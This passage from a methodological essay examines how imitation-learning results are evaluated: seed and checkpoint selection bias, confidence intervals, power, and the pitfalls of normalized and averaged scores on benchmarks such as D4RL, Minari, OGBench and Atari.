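On Humanoid, PWIL either beat the demonstrator by 32% or fell at least 28% short, depending on where its settings came from. Some of this difference arises because different tasks work best with different settings. But the settings that produced the 32% gain were selected using the true reward, so this selection method can't be used when the true reward is unavailable.

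Part of the gain from picking the best seed is luck. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three seeds averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 312, a learner that only matched its demonstrator on average would appear to beat it by about 264 points. Throughout their D-REX table, Brown and colleagues report the best of three seeds, chosen by true return, and not the average of all three.

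Selecting checkpoints causes the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined DER and CURL, two methods for learning Atari games. CURL had appeared better, but its evaluation protocol used maximum scores. Under the same protocol, DER scored far above CURL.

Minari's published scores also come from the best checkpoint, and Younis and colleagues warn that this makes them optimistic. On the expert datasets, where a score of 100 equals the recordings' average return, cloning scored 105.6 on HalfCheetah and 108.4 on Hopper. Choosing the best checkpoint probably explains at least part of the excess over 100, because each checkpoint was scored on only ten episodes.

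A simple remedy is to decide in advance which checkpoints will count toward the reported score. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data, has such a rule. According to *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025), OGBench's published results average the evaluations after 800,000, 900,000 and 1 million training steps, over eight seeds.

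Hyperparameter settings are more difficult to choose fairly. Hussenot and colleagues tested several substitutes for true return, and the most reliable was the distance between the states the learner visited and those the demonstrator visited. This measure is a poor choice when the learner is supposed to exceed its demonstrator. Demonstrator B takes a detour, so the measure would favor a policy that copies the detour over one that walks straight to the goal.

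The learned reward doesn't have that built-in preference, but in adversarial imitation it keeps changing, so returns computed at different points in training or in different runs aren't comparable. In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024), the raw learned return rose and then fell during training on Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, but the true return did not follow that pattern. A relative version of the learned return tracked the true return better.

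The safest choice is to tune settings on some tasks, using their true rewards, and then test on others with those settings fixed. Wan and colleagues did something similar with the weight of FM-IRL's penalty, which they chose on the block-lifting task and used in all their main experiments. This is fair for Walker2d, but for block-lifting they selected the weight by true performance. Transferred settings usually perform worse than settings chosen on the test task, as the table shows, so this approach is more likely to understate a method's ability than to exaggerate it.

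### Is 2,093 better than 1,966?

Even without selection, a higher average can be due to chance. FM-IRL had an average return of 2,093 on Walker2d when it learned from a demonstrator with a return of 1,966. The standard deviation over four seeds was 312. The standard error of the learner's average is therefore

312/√4 = 156.

With many seeds, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With only four, the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, and Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 3.18 instead. The interval is

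2,093 ± 3.18 × 156, or about 1,597 to 2,589.

The demonstrator's score of 1,966 is well inside the interval. The results are compatible with a learner anywhere from about 370 points worse than its demonstrator to about 620 points better, so they neither establish nor rule out an improvement.

This calculation treats 1,966 as exact. If it were the mean of ten episodes with a standard deviation of 500, it would have a standard error of 158. The lead of 128 would then be smaller than its own standard error, which would be √(156² + 158²), or 222.

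If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, a study would need 26 seeds for the interval around the learner's average to exclude the demonstrator's return. To have an 80% chance of this result, it would need about 50 seeds if the true lead were 128, or five or six if it were 600.

Running more episodes with the same four policies measures each policy more precisely, but showing how another training run would do requires more seeds. For example, D-REX's average of 2,072 on Hopper comes from 20 episodes with a standard deviation of 1,574, which gives an interval of about 1,335 to 2,809. The whole interval is above the best demonstration's 1,168, so this policy probably beat its demonstrations. But it was the best of three, and the interval doesn't show how the next one would do.

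Comparing a learner with several demonstrators makes it more likely that the learner will outscore at least one by chance. If its true performance equaled that of each of five demonstrators, its measured average would still have a 97% chance of being above at least one of theirs. A study should therefore report all five comparisons with intervals and decide beforehand which one it will base its main claim on.

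The t interval also assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, which fails when some runs succeed and others collapse. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed scores, avoids that assumption, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that it is less useful for a single task with few runs. Showing every seed's score is a good precaution, since four points take up little space. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend intervals over significance tests, because readers easily mistake a nonsignificant result for evidence of no difference.

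### Speed and survival in locomotion

Return in Hopper combines how fast the robot moves with how long it stays upright. Ignoring the small penalty for torque, a robot that hops at 1 meter per second for 1,000 steps earns 2,000, and so does one that hops at 3 meters per second and falls after 500 steps. The slower robot covers 8 meters and the faster one covers 12.

Reporting average speed, distance and episode length alongside return would show whether a learner's gain came from moving faster or surviving longer. HalfCheetah is a useful companion task because survival plays no part in it.

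Every method also needs to handle episode endings the same way. Orsini and colleagues found that the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the others in tasks where longer episodes correlate with better behavior. That advantage disappeared once they added the absorbing state.

Locomotion return has no obvious upper limit, since a robot might always run a little faster. The programs that recorded Minari's expert data get 1.34 times the return of D4RL's reference experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A learner that beat D4RL's Walker2d expert by 20% would still be well below Minari's, so beating an "expert" is meaningful only if readers know which expert was used.

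### Success, time and safety in navigation

Success rate cannot exceed 100%, so if the demonstrator reaches every goal, a learner can improve on it only by arriving sooner, taking a shorter path or being safer. If the demonstrator succeeds 92% of the time, a learner can improve on that by at most 8 percentage points, and small differences are hard to detect. Suppose a learner succeeds in 96 of 100 episodes and its demonstrator in 92. The standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance, even before considering variation between seeds.

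Researchers first need to check that the demonstrator was trying to do the test task. The program that collected D4RL's Maze2d data was mostly heading for other goals. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists the data's average scores as −12.55 for the U-shaped maze, −3.46 for the medium maze and −1.71 for the large one. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, so a random policy would beat this demonstrator. For a fair comparison, researchers should give the learner and the demonstrator the same starts and goals.

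OGBench raises a related problem because its "stitch" recordings cover at most four blocks of the maze, while test goals in the giant maze can be up to 30 blocks away, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025). Reaching a distant goal goes beyond any individual recording, but no recording attempts the whole trip, so the learner has no demonstrator to beat. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) similarly notes that OGBench's exploration data do not target any particular task. Combining a planner with the walking controller that produced the recordings would create a demonstrator for the full trip.

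Versions of a dataset can also have very different demonstrators. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that the recordings for one small D4RL ant maze average a score of only 1.0. When Younis and colleagues regenerated the ant maze data for Minari, their demonstrator succeeded more than 80% of the time. A learner that succeeds 60% of the time would therefore look much better than the old demonstrator but worse than the new one.

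Time is the natural measure once both the learner and the demonstrator usually succeed, but it is better to compare times only on the goals that both reached and to report the success rate separately. Otherwise, a learner can appear faster because it fails to reach the distant goals. Suppose a learner reaches only the 60 nearest of 100 goals, taking 50 steps on average, while the demonstrator reaches all 100 in an average of 80. The learner has the lower average even if the demonstrator averaged only 45 steps on those same 60 goals. Counting each failure as the maximum time corrects this, but the result then depends on an arbitrary time limit. The learner's average becomes 190 steps with a limit of 400, and 430 with a limit of 1,000.

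Scores based on path length ignore time spent standing still. Navigation researchers often multiply success, counted as 1 or 0, by the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path traveled. Demonstrator B travels ten squares where eight would be enough, so it scores 0.8. Demonstrator A also needs ten steps on average, but it stands still for two of them and travels only eight squares, so it scores a perfect 1. A learner that took A's route without pausing would also score 1, although it would arrive two steps sooner on average.

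Neither measure accounts for safety. A point mass that bounces off walls may arrive sooner than a careful demonstrator, and an ant may reach the goal with a gait that often tips it over. Counting collisions and falls would show whether the learner gained time by taking risks.

### Normalized scores

Raw returns from different tasks aren't comparable, so benchmarks rescale them. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives D4RL's formula:

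score = 100 × (learner's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

If a random policy earns 200, the expert 4,200 and the learner 2,200, the learner scores 50.

The expert here is a fixed reference for the task, which may not be the demonstrator. D4RL uses the same reference for every dataset in an environment. The medium Hopper data average 44.32 with a standard deviation of 12.27, and the medium-replay data, which include earlier stages of training, average 14.98. A learner's score alone therefore doesn't show how far it exceeds its demonstrator. A score of 50 beats the medium average by less than half a standard deviation and the medium-replay average by a wide margin.

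A score of 100 doesn't mean the same thing in every task. It is usually an expert's average, but in AntMaze it is an estimate of the highest possible score (*Value Memory Graph*, 2022). Minari's scale differs again because its experts are stronger. In Walker2d, a return that scores 100 in D4RL scores only about 67 in Minari, assuming a random policy earns close to zero.

To measure improvement over a demonstrator, it is clearer to use the demonstrator as the lower reference:

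share of the gap closed = (learner's return − demonstrator's return) / (optimal return − demonstrator's return).

On the floor of squares, a learner with a return of −9 closes half the gap between demonstrator A's −10 and the optimum of −8. On a conventional scale with 0 for a robot that never moves, A would score 97.8 and the learner 98.9, which makes the improvement look trivial.

FM-IRL achieved a return of 2,093 on Walker2d. The optimal return is unknown, but we can use the return of the strongest demonstrator in the same study, 5,357, as a substitute. The learner then closed about 4% of the gap between its demonstrator and the optimum, with a 95% interval from −11% to 18%. This measure becomes unstable when the demonstrator is nearly optimal, because it divides by a very small gap, so the raw difference between learner and demonstrator is more informative there.

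### Averaging across tasks

Many papers summarize their results by dividing the learner's score by the demonstrator's and averaging over tasks. The D-REX results show how misleading this average can be. The table gives the change from the best demonstration in each Atari game.

| Game | D-REX compared with the best demonstration |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider | +226% |
| Breakout | +61% |
| Enduro | +85% |
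| Pong | −168% |
| Q\*bert | +2,552% |
| Seaquest | +11% |
| Space Invaders | +21% |

Brown and colleagues report an average improvement of 39%, which excludes Q\*bert because the agent exploited a loophole in that game. Including it would raise the average to 398%, but nearly all of the apparent improvement would then come from one game, much as Q\*bert inflated ILDE's average ratio.

Pong distorts the average in the other direction. Its scores run from −21 to 21, so zero has no special meaning and dividing a negative score by a positive one does not give a sensible ratio. Counting Pong's points from −21 instead would change its figure from −168% to −67% and the six-game average from 39% to 56%, with no change in how anyone played.

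Normalized scores remove the problem with zero, but one extreme task can still dominate their mean. In Agarwal and colleagues' survey of Atari results, some methods had normalized scores above 50 on a single game, on a scale where 1 is human performance. The median avoids this but ignores most of the information, and it doesn't change even if scores on nearly half the tasks fall to zero. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. To estimate its uncertainty, they resample the runs within each task many times and recalculate the mean. In their tests, the resulting intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

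The interquartile mean can hide a method's collapse on a single task. With six tasks and ten seeds each, it drops the lowest 15 of 60 runs, which could include all ten runs on that task. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. If scores are scaled so that each demonstrator's average is 1, the curve's height at 1 is the share of runs that beat their demonstrator's average. A separate curve for each kind of demonstrator flaw would show whether those runs came only from noisy demonstrators or also from ones with consistent bad habits.
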